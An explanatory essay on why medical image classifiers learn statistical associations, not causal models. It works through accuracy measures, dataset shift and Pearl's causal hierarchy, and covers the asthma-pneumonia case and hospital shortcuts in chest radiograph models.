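# Pattern recognition without causal models: why medical AI depends on the match between clinical data and training data

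## What does a diagnostic image model learn, and how is its accuracy measured?

A diagnostic image model is a computer program that estimates from a medical image, such as a chest radiograph or a close-up photograph of a mole, whether a disease is present. Developers rarely write its rules by hand. They collect images with known diagnoses and use a fitting procedure to search for pixel patterns that accompany each diagnosis, hence the name pattern recognition. Most such programs contain no explicit account of how a disease changes the body or how a scanner turns a body into an image, but they can still be very accurate. Developers measure that accuracy on particular images from particular hospitals, so the resulting figure is evidence about accuracy on similar images. Accuracy may fall, stay the same or occasionally rise when the program is used elsewhere.

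In *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Alshahrani (2026) counted 1,614 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by the end of June 2026. Radiology accounted for 1,230 of them, or 76%. In December, ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that tests medical equipment, also put the total above 1,600. Authorisation permits a device to be sold, so the total gives little indication of how many hospitals use these products. The list counts successive versions of one product separately (Alshahrani arrives at 1,195 distinct devices), and 399 entries are scanners and other imaging systems with some AI function built in.

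### From labelled images to a flag

In a hypothetical example, three hospitals supply 100,000 chest radiographs from the past several years to train a pneumonia classifier. Each image is labeled 1 for pneumonia or 0 for no pneumonia. The computer stores each radiograph as a grid of brightness values, which at 512 by 512 pixels contains 262,144 numbers. The model is a long formula, usually a neural network, that combines these numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic into a single score between 0 and 1. Its parameters, millions of adjustable constants, determine the score each image receives.

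Before training, the scores are useless. The training procedure runs a small batch of images through the formula and compares each score, s, with its label by computing a penalty, commonly −log(s) for an image with pneumonia and −log(1−s) for an image without. If a patient has pneumonia, a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11, while a score of 0.1 gives 2.30. The procedure uses calculus to find which direction to change each parameter to lower the average penalty. It changes all the parameters slightly in those directions, then repeats this with the next batch, going through the whole collection many times.

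This process moves the score for an image toward the value with the lowest average penalty, which is the share of similar images in the training data that have the disease label. Suppose the collection contains ten radiographs so alike that the formula gives them all the same score, and three of the ten are labeled pneumonia. A score of 0.5 gives an average penalty of 0.69, a score of 0.1 gives 0.76, and a score of 0.3 gives 0.61, the lowest possible. More generally, if a fraction p of such images has the label, the average penalty for a score s is −p log(s) − (1−p) log(1−s). Its slope is zero where p/s equals (1−p)/(1−s), which happens when s equals p.

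Statisticians write this target as P(Y|X), the probability of the label Y given the image X. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes predictive modelling of medical images in general as estimating this quantity. The pneumonia classifier estimates P_train(Y|X), where the subscript shows that the probability refers to frequencies in the training data (the labelled examples from which the procedure fits the parameters). The distribution of a collection of images is how often each combination of image, patient and diagnosis occurs in it, and the penalty is averaged only over the training data's distribution. The penalty contains no term for lungs or bacteria, so the model can learn any pixel pattern that lowers the average.

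Hardly any two radiographs are that alike, so the model has to pool information across less similar images, and the fitted parameters determine which similarities count. This can work very well when the training data contain many images similar to the new one, but when they contain none, the fitting has put almost no constraint on the score. The formula still returns a number for any image, even a photograph of a bicycle. Castro and colleagues make the general point that there are no guarantees about performance on kinds of variation that the training data lack.

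To use the model's scores in a clinic, the hospital or the manufacturer sets an operating threshold, say 0.3. The software flags every radiograph that scores above it, perhaps by moving the image to the top of the radiologist's reading list. With a lower threshold, the software misses fewer cases of pneumonia but raises more false alarms. Training does not determine the right balance, so whoever sets the threshold has to judge how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed case.

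### Where the labels come from

The model can only estimate what the labels record, and labels vary widely in quality. For a suspected skin cancer, the label may come from a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines the tissue. Castro and colleagues treat this as a gold-standard proxy for whether cancer is present. But doctors order a biopsy only when a mole looks suspicious, so a collection of biopsied moles leaves out most of the harmless-looking ones and does not represent pigmented moles in general.

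The label is often an expert's reading of the image. A model that fits such labels perfectly has learnt to reproduce the experts' readings, including their habits and mistakes. Castro and colleagues give the example of brain scans on which radiologists have outlined tumours by hand. A model trained on these outlines learns to reproduce the radiologists' way of drawing them, and the outlines may not match the tumour's true edge.

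Collections as large as the one in the example have too many images for anyone to reread, so developers run a text-processing program over the existing radiology reports to extract a label from each. The program can misread a phrase such as "pneumonia cannot be excluded". Castro and colleagues raise a less obvious problem: the radiologist may have relied on blood tests or other results when writing the report, and these may have mattered more than the image. The label then contains information that is not in the pixels. If the pneumonia classifier's labels come from reports, its score strictly estimates the probability that a report from one of the three hospitals would mention pneumonia. That is close to the probability of pneumonia, but how close depends on the hospitals' reporting habits.

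### What a test set can support

A model with millions of parameters can nearly memorise its training images. It may lower the penalty by relying on accidental details of individual patients, such as an old rib fracture that a few people with pneumonia happen to have. This is called overfitting, and it results in a low error on the training images but a clearly higher error on new images from the same source.

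To detect it, developers divide the collection before they begin. In the example, a random 80,000 images form the training set, 10,000 the tuning set and 10,000 the test set, with all images of one patient kept together so that no patient appears on both sides. The procedure fits the parameters on the training set. Developers use the tuning set during training, to decide when to stop, which version of the model to keep and where to put the threshold. They open the test set only once everything else is fixed. (Machine-learning papers usually call the tuning set the "validation set". The name invites confusion, because in medicine validation means testing a finished model.)

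Developers who look at the test result, change the model and test again gradually fit their choices to the test set. Castro and colleagues warn that the reported performance can then become unrealistic, which they call a major problem for regulators. The remedy is to test the model on images that nobody has used yet.

Even if the developers did all this impeccably and had ten million images from the three hospitals instead of 100,000, the test would not show how accurate the model would be at a fourth hospital. With that much data, overfitting would almost disappear, and the scores could come very close to P_train(Y|X). But a random split ensures that the test images come from the same distribution as the training images, so the test detects overfitting well and cannot reveal what happens under a different distribution. At the fourth hospital, the X-ray machines may produce a different contrast,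 or the radiologists may use the word "pneumonia" more freely. Accuracy is also an average over patients, so it can change with the mix of easy and hard cases even if each score remains as good an estimate as before. Any such difference between the training data and the deployment data (the images and patients a system is used on in clinical practice) is called dataset shift. Unlike overfitting, which is a failure to learn the training distribution, dataset shift can make a model less accurate even if it has learnt that distribution perfectly.

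Researchers distinguish internal validation, which tests a model on new cases from the hospitals that supplied the training data, from external validation, which tests it on cases from other hospitals. Castro and colleagues illustrate how the results can differ with a hypothetical team that builds a prostate-cancer detector from an earlier study's scans and plans to evaluate it at many centres. The earlier study admitted only certain patients, and the new centres may differ in both patient mix and cancer frequency, so the detector may perform well on the study's scans but less well at the new centres.

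External validation is stronger evidence, but it has the same limitation. A good result at five outside hospitals supports a claim about those five, and about a sixth only to the extent that it resembles them. Castro and colleagues observe that without some assumption about how hospitals differ, performance in a new setting can be arbitrarily poor. For evidence about its own setting, a hospital needs local validation, which means testing the system on its own cases. This takes work because images in routine use arrive without verified labels. Castro and colleagues also point out that until someone supplies the true diagnoses, a system's accuracy in clinical use is difficult or impossible to assess.

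### Reading the measures off 1,000 patients

"Accuracy" covers several quantities, and one can change without the others changing. The table gives invented results for 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia. The classifier gives only four different scores, to keep the arithmetic simple. The column of inflated scores is used later.

| Score | Inflated score | Patients | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia |
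|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 70 | 35 | 35 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 180 | 18 | 162 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 700 | 7 | 693 |
| **Total** | | **1,000** | **100** | **900** |

With the operating threshold at 0.3, the software flags the 120 patients in the top two rows. Sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it flags, is 75 of 100, or 75%. Specificity, the share of healthy patients it does not flag, is 855 of 900, or 95%. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, is 75 of 120, or 62.5%. Overall, 93% of its decisions are correct, only slightly better than the 90% that a program would reach on the same patients by never flagging anyone.

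If the hospital lowers the threshold to 0.05, the software flags 300 patients. Sensitivity rises to 93%, but specificity falls to 77% and positive predictive value to 31%. Sensitivity is therefore of little use as a measure of accuracy when it is reported without the threshold and specificity.

Positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is. If the threshold stays at 0.3, with 75% sensitivity and 95% specificity, but only 20 of the 1,000 patients have pneumonia, the software flags 15 patients with pneumonia and 49 without it. Fewer than a quarter of its flags are correct.

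The number of patients in the test also affects how precisely it measures accuracy. With 100 pneumonia patients, a measured sensitivity of 75% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 82%. That interval accounts for chance variation among patients at the same hospitals, but not for differences at other hospitals.

All these figures compare a model's flags with labels, so they don't measure whether patients fare better. Few researchers have studied that. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for evaluations of outcomes such as death or readmission and found them for only three of the 1,357 cleared devices.

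Researchers often want a measure that does not depend on a threshold, and they usually choose the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. An equivalent definition that is easier to use is the probability that a random diseased patient scores higher than a random healthy one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. The diseased patient scores higher in 82,695 of them, counting ties as half, which gives an AUC of 0.92.

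The AUC measures how the scores rank patients, not how large the scores are. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and it is perfect in the first column of the table. For example, half of the 70 patients with a score of 0.50 have pneumonia, and the scores of all 1,000 patients add up to 100, the true number of cases.

The same model might give the inflated scores instead, perhaps because a new X-ray machine produces slightly different images. Every patient would keep the same place in the ranking, so the AUC would still be 0.92, but the scores would add up to about 210 expected cases when there are only 100. With the threshold still at 0.3, the software would flag 300 patients instead of 120, and false alarms would rise from 45 to 207. Scores that are too low are more dangerous. If the scores shrank so that only the top row stayed above 0.3,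 the AUC would still be 0.92, but the software would flag only 50 patients and miss 60 of the 100 with pneumonia.

In both cases a new threshold would correct the problem. Setting it to 0.6 for the inflated scores brings the number of flags back to 120, for the same patients as before. But the hospital needs local cases with verified diagnoses to find that value, and an AUC from the manufacturer's test set doesn't show that the threshold needs to change.

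## How does recognising patterns differ from reasoning about causes?

The pneumonia classifier's score estimates an association, which is how often images of a certain kind carry the label "pneumonia". This is all a doctor needs for many purposes. But associations alone cannot answer some questions about a hospital, even though these can sound much like the questions they do answer. Suppose staff use portable X-ray machines at the bedside for patients who are too ill to travel, and a fixed machine in the radiology department for most others. Patients imaged on a portable machine are then more likely to have pneumonia, but moving a patient to a portable machine does not cause pneumonia.

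### Three questions about one scanner

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he explains that information from one level is not enough to answer questions at a higher one. The invented figures below, for 1,000 hospital patients, show why.

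| Patients | On a portable machine | Of these, with pneumonia | On the fixed machine | Of these, with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill (200) | 180 | 54 | 20 | 6 |
| Less ill (800) | 80 | 4 | 720 | 36 |
| **Total (1,000)** | **260** | **58** | **740** | **42** |

An association question concerns what an observation indicates about something else. Of the 260 patients scanned on a portable machine, 58 have pneumonia, so P(pneumonia | portable) is 0.22. For the fixed machine it is 0.06. Supervised learning, which fits a model to labelled examples, answers such questions. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still places it at the level of association.

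An intervention question asks what would happen if somebody changed something. If the hospital scanned all 1,000 patients on portable machines, 100 of them would have pneumonia, exactly as before. Pearl writes this as P(pneumonia | do(portable)) = 0.10, where "do" marks a value that someone sets instead of merely observing it. The table yields the same figure if one takes the pneumonia rate on portable machines in each severity group (30% and 5%) and weights it by the group's share of all patients:

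0.30 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.10

The association weights the same two rates differently. Severely ill patients make up 20% of the hospital's patients but 69% of those on portable machines, so the result is 0.30 × 0.69 + 0.05 × 0.31 = 0.22. The first calculation works only if severity accounts for everything that affects both the choice of machine and the risk of pneumonia, which someone has to know or assume. Pearl argues that passive observations alone can't supply the answer, "regardless of how big the data".

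A counterfactual question concerns what would have happened in a particular case, given what actually happened. For example, if the software missed a patient's pneumonia on a portable image, would it have flagged her on the fixed machine? Even a good experiment may not answer this. Suppose that in a randomised comparison the software misses 40 of every 100 pneumonia patients on portable machines and 20 of every 100 on the fixed one. If the 20 it would miss on the fixed machine are all among the 40 it would miss on portable machines, it would have flagged half of those 40 on the fixed machine. If the two groups don't overlap, it would have flagged all 40. The experiment is compatible with both possibilities and anything in between. Staff could settle the matter for a scan by imaging the patient on both machines. They can't do the same for a drug, because nobody can rerun a trial on the treated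 patients to see how they would have fared untreated.

### The hospital as a causal diagram

The answer of 0.10 relied on the fact that X-ray machines don't cause pneumonia, which is not in the table. A causal model records such knowledge by describing which variables influence which others. Researchers usually draw it as a set of arrows, and it can be used to derive the effects of changes.

In the causal diagram for this hospital, an arrow runs from severity to ward because staff put the sickest patients in intensive care. Another runs from ward to scanner because intensive care uses portable machines, and a third runs from scanner to image because portable images look different. A separate path runs from severity to disease, because very ill patients catch pneumonia more easily, and from disease to image, because an infected lung looks whiter on a radiograph. No arrow joins scanner and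 disease, but they are associated because both depend on severity. Severity is therefore a confounder, a factor that creates an association between the image and the label by influencing both.

Data can show that a diagram is wrong. If the scanner is connected to the disease only through severity, equally ill patients should have the same pneumonia rate on either machine. In the table they do (30% in one group and 5% in the other). If the rates had differed, the diagram would have been incomplete. But agreement with the data doesn't prove a diagram right, and Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, note that several diagrams typically pass tests of this sort. The same table would fit a hospital in which pneumonia makes patients severely ill, rather than the reverse. The difference matters to anyone planning intensive care beds, because preventing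 every case of pneumonia would leave 200 severely ill patients if the arrow runs from severity to disease, but about 156 if it runs from disease to severity.

### Predicting a cause from its effect

One of these arrows runs from pneumonia to the image, because pneumonia changes the image. The classifier works in the opposite direction, inferring pneumonia from the image. Schölkopf and colleagues call this anticausal prediction. In their handwriting example, a person intends to write a 7, the intention produces the marks on the paper, and a program infers the intended digit from the marks.

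Imaging tasks can be causal or anticausal. Castro and colleagues distinguish them by asking whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. Editing a photograph of a mole would not change the result of a biopsy, so predicting that result from the photograph is anticausal. But the edit could change a dermatologist's verdict of "benign" or "suspicious" based on the photograph, so the image is a cause of that label and the prediction runs in the causal direction. The photograph and the software may be the same in both tasks.

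The direction matters because it suggests which quantities will stay constant when a hospital's patients change. With X for the image and Y for the disease, Bayes' rule states that

P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) × P(Y) / P(X)

P(X|Y) describes how a disease looks in the clinical data, and P(Y) describes how common it is. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the way a cause produces its effects does not depend on how common the cause is, so P(X|Y) can stay the same when P(Y) changes. P(Y|X), the probability of disease given the data, then has to change, and this is what the classifier is trained to estimate.

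The earlier table of scores shows how far off the model's score can be when pneumonia becomes less common. Of the 70 patients whose images scored 0.50, 35 were among the 100 with pneumonia and 35 were among the 900 without. Suppose only 20 in 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and it looks the same as before. About 7 patients with pneumonia and 38 without it will now have such images, so the correct score is 7 in 45, or 0.16, but the model will still return 0.50. Bayes' rule gives the corrected score from the new prevalence, with no retraining, but only if pneumonia does look the same. That is quite plausible as far as the physics of X-rays is concerned, but less so for patients, since a clinic with fewer cases of pneumonia may also see milder ones.

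When the label is an expert's reading of the image, P(Y|X), the probability of a label given the image, describes how that expert labels images. It need not change for a different group of patients, but it may change if a different expert supplies the labels.

### What a causal model adds

A purely associative predictor can be the best possible one while the distribution of the data stays fixed. Suppose the type of machine is the only clue available. A model that ignores it gives every patient a score of 0.10, with an average penalty of 0.33. A model that uses it gives scores of 0.22 and 0.06 for the two types of machine, which lowers the average penalty to 0.30. Causal knowledge can't improve on that with the same clue and plenty of data from the same hospital. Schölkopf and colleagues make the same point with storks, whose numbers correlate with human birth rates. Stork counts may therefore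 predict births quite well, but breeding more storks would not raise the birth rate.

Suppose the fixed machine breaks down and staff scan everyone on portable ones. The model gives every patient a 0.22 probability of pneumonia, predicting about 220 cases although there are still only 100. Anyone with the causal diagram could have foreseen this, because the breakdown changes how staff choose a scanner but none of the other arrows. The type of machine no longer indicates anything about the patient, while the white patches that pneumonia produces on a portable image still indicate the disease as they did before. Using either cue lowered the model's penalty in training. Researchers call the type of machine a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease.

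A causal model therefore also lets us predict which associations will survive a given change, provided we know what changed. If the hospital also buys portable machines of a new make, the arrow from scanner to image changes too, and the diagram alone can't show how much accuracy will be lost. Pearl similarly writes that a system can't be expected to perform well under new conditions unless the changes are "localized and identified". He also claims that robustness requires a causal model of the environment, and theorists have since proved a version of this claim for certain kinds of agent.

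A causal model can also answer questions about treatment. A well-known case from pneumonia care shows what may happen when a hospital tries to answer them using associations.

### How asthma came to look protective

In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up one weight for each feature.

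Another program in the project produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because patients with a history of asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. In a later talk, *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) attributed the pattern partly to people with asthma often seeking care sooner.

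The rule correctly predicted deaths under the usual care. But the project's aim was to decide whom to send home, which requires the probability of death if doctors withhold that care, P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)). The researchers considered this risk much higher for people with asthma. A program that recommended home treatment for them because of their good survival would have taken away the care that kept them alive.

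The team assumed that the neural networks had learnt the same asthma pattern and decided not to use them on patients. They knew several ways to correct this pattern, but they worried that the networks might have learnt similar ones that nobody could see. For example, if pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, the networks would rate pregnancy as protective. The logistic regression model had learnt the asthma pattern too, but the team chose it because anyone could find the weight responsible and change it. They noticed the danger in time, and no patient came to harm.

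Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to records of 14,199 patients from the project, 1,542 of whom had died. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again appeared protective. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. They suspected that patients with these conditions had also received earlier and more aggressive care, but called for further investigation. The records could not have confirmed this, because the 46 features included no measure of the treatment patients received.

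A test set does not reveal this problem, because its patients received the same kind of care as the training patients, and a model scores better on it by treating asthma as protective. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, described the unrepaired model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. The repair has to come from medical knowledge because it means overruling what the data show. It would be harder in an image classifier, because a network with millions of parameters has no single weight for "portable machine" that an engineer could set to zero.

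### A test of counterfactual diagnosis

If associations can mislead in this way, a program that reasons about causes might make better diagnoses. Richens, Lee and Johri (2020), in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*, tested the idea on written case descriptions. They give the example of an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema is common among elderly smokers, so he may well have it, but it probably isn't causing these symptoms. Angina would explain them better.

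Their program used a network of arrows from risk factors to hundreds of diseases and from diseases to symptoms. Doctors and epidemiologists had set its probabilities from epidemiological data, medical sources and expert judgement. The researchers ranked the diseases in two ways. The associative ranking used the probability that the patient has the disease, given the evidence. The counterfactual ranking used the number of the patient's symptoms expected to persist if every other possible cause were absent. In an invented version of the smoker's case, emphysema has a probability of 0.5 but would on average sustain only 0.1 of his symptoms if present, while angina has a probability of 0.3 and would sustain two. The associative ranking puts emphysema first. The counterfactual ranking puts angina first, with a score of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 against 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for emphysema.

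A separate panel of doctors wrote 1,671 vignettes, each a short description of a patient with a known disease. Another 44 doctors each diagnosed at least 50 vignettes by listing the likely diseases. The program produced a list as long as the doctor's from the same evidence, except for some free-text notes that only the doctors saw. An answer counted as correct if the list contained the true disease.

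| | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 71.40% |
| Associative ranking | 72.52% |
| Counterfactual ranking | 77.26% |

The associative ranking was about as good as the average doctor, and the counterfactual ranking was in the top quarter of doctors. Most of the gain came further down the lists. When only the top-ranked disease counted, the counterfactual ranking was 2.5% more accurate. It placed the true disease higher than the associative ranking did in 24.7% of all vignettes and lower in 1.9%. The share of vignettes where it placed the true disease higher rose to 29.2% for rare diseases and 32.9% for very rare ones.

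Both rankings used the same expert-built causal network, so the experiment isolates the effect of the question put to the network. It did not compare causal models with neural networks, and it used no images. The vignettes may also have favoured the counterfactual ranking. The vignette writers began with a disease and described a patient who had it, so the true disease would tend to explain the symptoms well, whereas real patients often have several diseases at once. All three researchers worked for Babylon Health, whose name is also on the published code. *Author Correction* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2021) corrected the article's original declaration that there were no competing interests.

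The result has limited relevance to the pneumonia classifier. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that association may be enough in simple cases with a single disease, and the advantage of the counterfactual ranking is in choosing among competing explanations.

### Do doctors reason causally?

Richens and colleagues contrast associative programs with doctors, who select the diseases that best explain a patient's symptoms. This is a reasonable account of what a diagnosis means, and *The causal explanatory functions of medical diagnoses* similarly describes a diagnosis as identifying the pathology that caused the findings. How doctors reach a diagnosis is a separate question, and much of the research on it describes pattern recognition.

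*How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020) reviews several decades of these studies. In some of them, radiologists detected abnormalities with about 70% accuracy after seeing an image for only 200 milliseconds, which is too short to think through a mechanism. The patterns doctors recognise can also include irrelevant details, much as a classifier's can include the type of X-ray machine. In one experiment, a resemblance to an earlier case influenced the diagnosis even when the two patients shared only something like an occupation.

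Experienced doctors still seem to use causal knowledge when they recognise patterns. Medical students begin by working out symptoms step by step from the biology. Given a patient with an infected heart valve and sepsis, they trace the illness from contaminated syringes through each stage to the symptoms, while experienced doctors use the single concept "sepsis" to cover most of the chain. Schmidt and Mamede call this causal knowledge "encapsulated", and indirect tests suggest that doctors still draw on it unconsciously. Causal knowledge also seems to improve the patterns themselves. Students who learnt why a disease produces its symptoms diagnosed it more accurately after a delay than students who had learnt only the list of symptoms.

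Experienced doctors turn to slower analysis when a case is unfamiliar, ambiguous or particularly complex, according to *Exploring tutor perceptions and current practices in facilitating diagnostic reasoning*. *Diagnostic Reasoning across the Medical Education Continuum* reports that experts do the same outside their own field. Slow analysis need not be causal, since a doctor can weigh two diagnoses by checking which symptoms usually accompany each. But doctors can also reason from biological mechanisms when a case fits no pattern they know. In the studies that Schmidt and Mamede review, explaining a case aloud helped students most when the case was unfamiliar and required a lot of biomedical knowledge.

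Human accuracy also depends on the setting. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had breast radiologists reread 758 mammograms from routine screening in Sweden. Half were from women who received a cancer diagnosis within two years, a far higher proportion than in ordinary screening, and nobody told the new readers the proportion.

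| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, after consensus | 61% | 98% |
| Study with half cancers, after consensus | 81% | 67% |
| AI system alone, same images | 69% | 96% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study's readers gradually realised how common cancer was and unintentionally became readier to flag an image. The comparison can't establish this, because the original readers were different people and had access to biopsy histories and reported symptoms. The new readers also knew that their decisions wouldn't lead to any woman being called back. Still, a lower threshold makes sense when half the patients have cancer, and if this explanation is right, the radiologists adopted one without seeing any verified diagnoses. The AI system had a fixed threshold, which an earlier study had set to match the specificity of radiologists in ordinary screening, and it stayed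 near that specificity. This stability is useful if the hospital wants screening performance, but the software can't detect that the patients have changed.

Doctors recognise patterns most of the time, and the program that Richens and colleagues built answers counterfactual questions because experts gave it a causal model. The distinction between recognising patterns and reasoning about causes is therefore not simply one between machines and doctors. *Critique of impure reason*, a 2025 review of medical language models, describes their capacity for causal reasoning as debated, but credits GPT-4 with inferring the direction of causes well enough to diagnose nerve pain accurately. A correct diagnosis is weak evidence of causal reasoning, because these models learn from large amounts of text, and medical texts already state many of the relationships. The pneumonia classifier is a clearer case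 of pattern recognition. A radiologist who learns that the fixed machine has broken down knows to stop treating a portable image as a sign of severe illness, but the classifier receives only the pixels and applies the associations it learnt before the breakdown.

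## Why do models learn cues that fail at another hospital?

The portable X-ray machine was a hypothetical example of a shortcut, but researchers have found real diagnostic models relying on similar cues, such as the hospital that supplied an image, a metal letter in its corner, a tube in the patient's chest or ink on the skin. Most of these studies date from 2018 to 2021, and developers have since adopted newer models, but the studies still show how a shortcut gets into a model and why an ordinary test set doesn't reveal it.

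### How training favours a shortcut

Training rewards any cue that lowers the average penalty, whether or not it is a sign of disease, and shortcuts are often easier to learn than real signs. Suppose half of the training images show pneumonia, and a very simple model adds up two weighted features. One is a bright printed marker, present in 90% of the images with pneumonia and 10% of the others. The other is a white patch in the lung, present in 95% of the images with pneumonia and 5% of the others. The patch is the better cue but it is five times fainter, so it counts as +0.2 when present and −0.2 when absent, while the marker counts as +1 or −1. Both weights begin at zero, which gives every image a score of 0.5. Training then changes each weight in proportion to the average of

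(label − score) × feature value

For the marker this average is 0.5 × 1 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.40, and for the patch it is 0.5 × 0.2 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.09, so the marker's weight grows more than four times as fast at first. Once the marker alone has moved the scores to 0.9 and 0.1, most of the error is gone, and the patch's average falls to about 0.03 if the two cues err independently. If the marker predicted the label perfectly, the patch's average would approach zero.

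With enough training, this model would learn to use both cues. But developers usually stop training once results on the tuning set no longer improve, and a real network has many more cues to choose from. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues agree with earlier researchers that seemingly arbitrary details, such as the fitting procedure, can make some solutions easier to reach than others, and that this needs more study.

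A random split gives the test set the same associations as the training set, so a shortcut raises the test score too. The shortcut fails at a hospital where its association with the disease is absent or reversed.

### Recognising the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, observed this with 158,323 chest radiographs from three US hospital systems. The National Institutes of Health Clinical Center supplied 112,120 images, 1.2% of them labelled as pneumonia, Mount Sinai Hospital supplied 42,396 (34.2%), and the Indiana University network supplied 3,807 (1.0%). Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's labelling program was also more liberal, counting a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia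 as a possibility.

The researchers trained the same type of neural network on images from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, and tested each version on new patients. The table gives the AUCs.

| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
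| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 when tested on the two together, but only 0.815 at Indiana. More surprisingly, it reached only 0.733 and 0.805 when tested on each training hospital separately.

The difference in prevalence explains this. A model could ignore the image and rank every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient. In the full collection, 14,515 of the 15,868 images with pneumonia (91.5%) came from Mount Sinai, and 110,767 of the 138,648 images without it (79.9%) came from NIH. The AUC compares every diseased patient with every healthy one, which gives three kinds of pair.

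| Diseased patient from | Healthy patient from | Share of pairs | Contribution to AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 0.915 × 0.799 = 0.731 | 0.731 (correct) |
| Same hospital as the healthy patient | Same hospital as the diseased patient | 0.915 × 0.201 + 0.085 × 0.799 = 0.252 | 0.126 (ties count half) |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 0.085 × 0.201 = 0.017 | 0 (wrong) |

The total is 0.857. Zech and colleagues did the same calculation using only the test images and got 0.861. Knowing only the hospital therefore gives a higher AUC than any of their models achieved within a single hospital.

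We can nearly reproduce the 0.931 from the same table. Suppose a model ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and ranks patients within each hospital with the AUCs of 0.805 and 0.733 that the researchers measured. The pairs of patients from the same hospital, which were previously ties, then contribute about 0.198 instead of 0.126, which brings the total to 0.93. This doesn't prove that the network worked in exactly this way, but telling the hospitals apart and ranking patients this well within each one would be enough to reach roughly its internal score.

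The score of the model trained on both hospitals therefore fell from 0.931 to 0.815 because it lost an advantage that existed only when the test mixed patients from two very different hospitals, not because it became worse at reading lungs. At Indiana, it did at least as well as the two models trained on one hospital each. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885, and neither single-hospital model did significantly worse at Indiana than on its own hospital's patients.

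To test whether prevalence was responsible, Zech and colleagues created five artificial groups, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. They kept the overall prevalence at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. They trained a new model on each group.

| Prevalence at NIH | Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Internal AUC | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
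| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When prevalence was equal across hospitals, knowing the hospital did not help predict the disease, and the model performed almost identically on internal and external tests. As the imbalance grew, the internal AUC rose to 0.899, but the AUC at Indiana did not rise. It may have fallen, but the confidence intervals overlap too much to be sure. A developer who chose the model with the highest internal AUC would have picked the one with the lowest AUC at Indiana.

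A model can use the hospital as a cue because it can identify the hospital from the pixels. Zech and colleagues trained another network to name the hospital system, and it correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Part of the explanation is a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. But cropping the corners would not have removed all the clues. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suggest that subtle differences in how hospitals take, process or compress images could be responsible.

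Training on images from a single hospital doesn't remove the problem either. A network correctly identified whether portable images came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department for all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so recognizing the department could help a model predict it. The researchers discovered only afterwards, by looking through the images, that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

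### Positive images from one source, negative images from another

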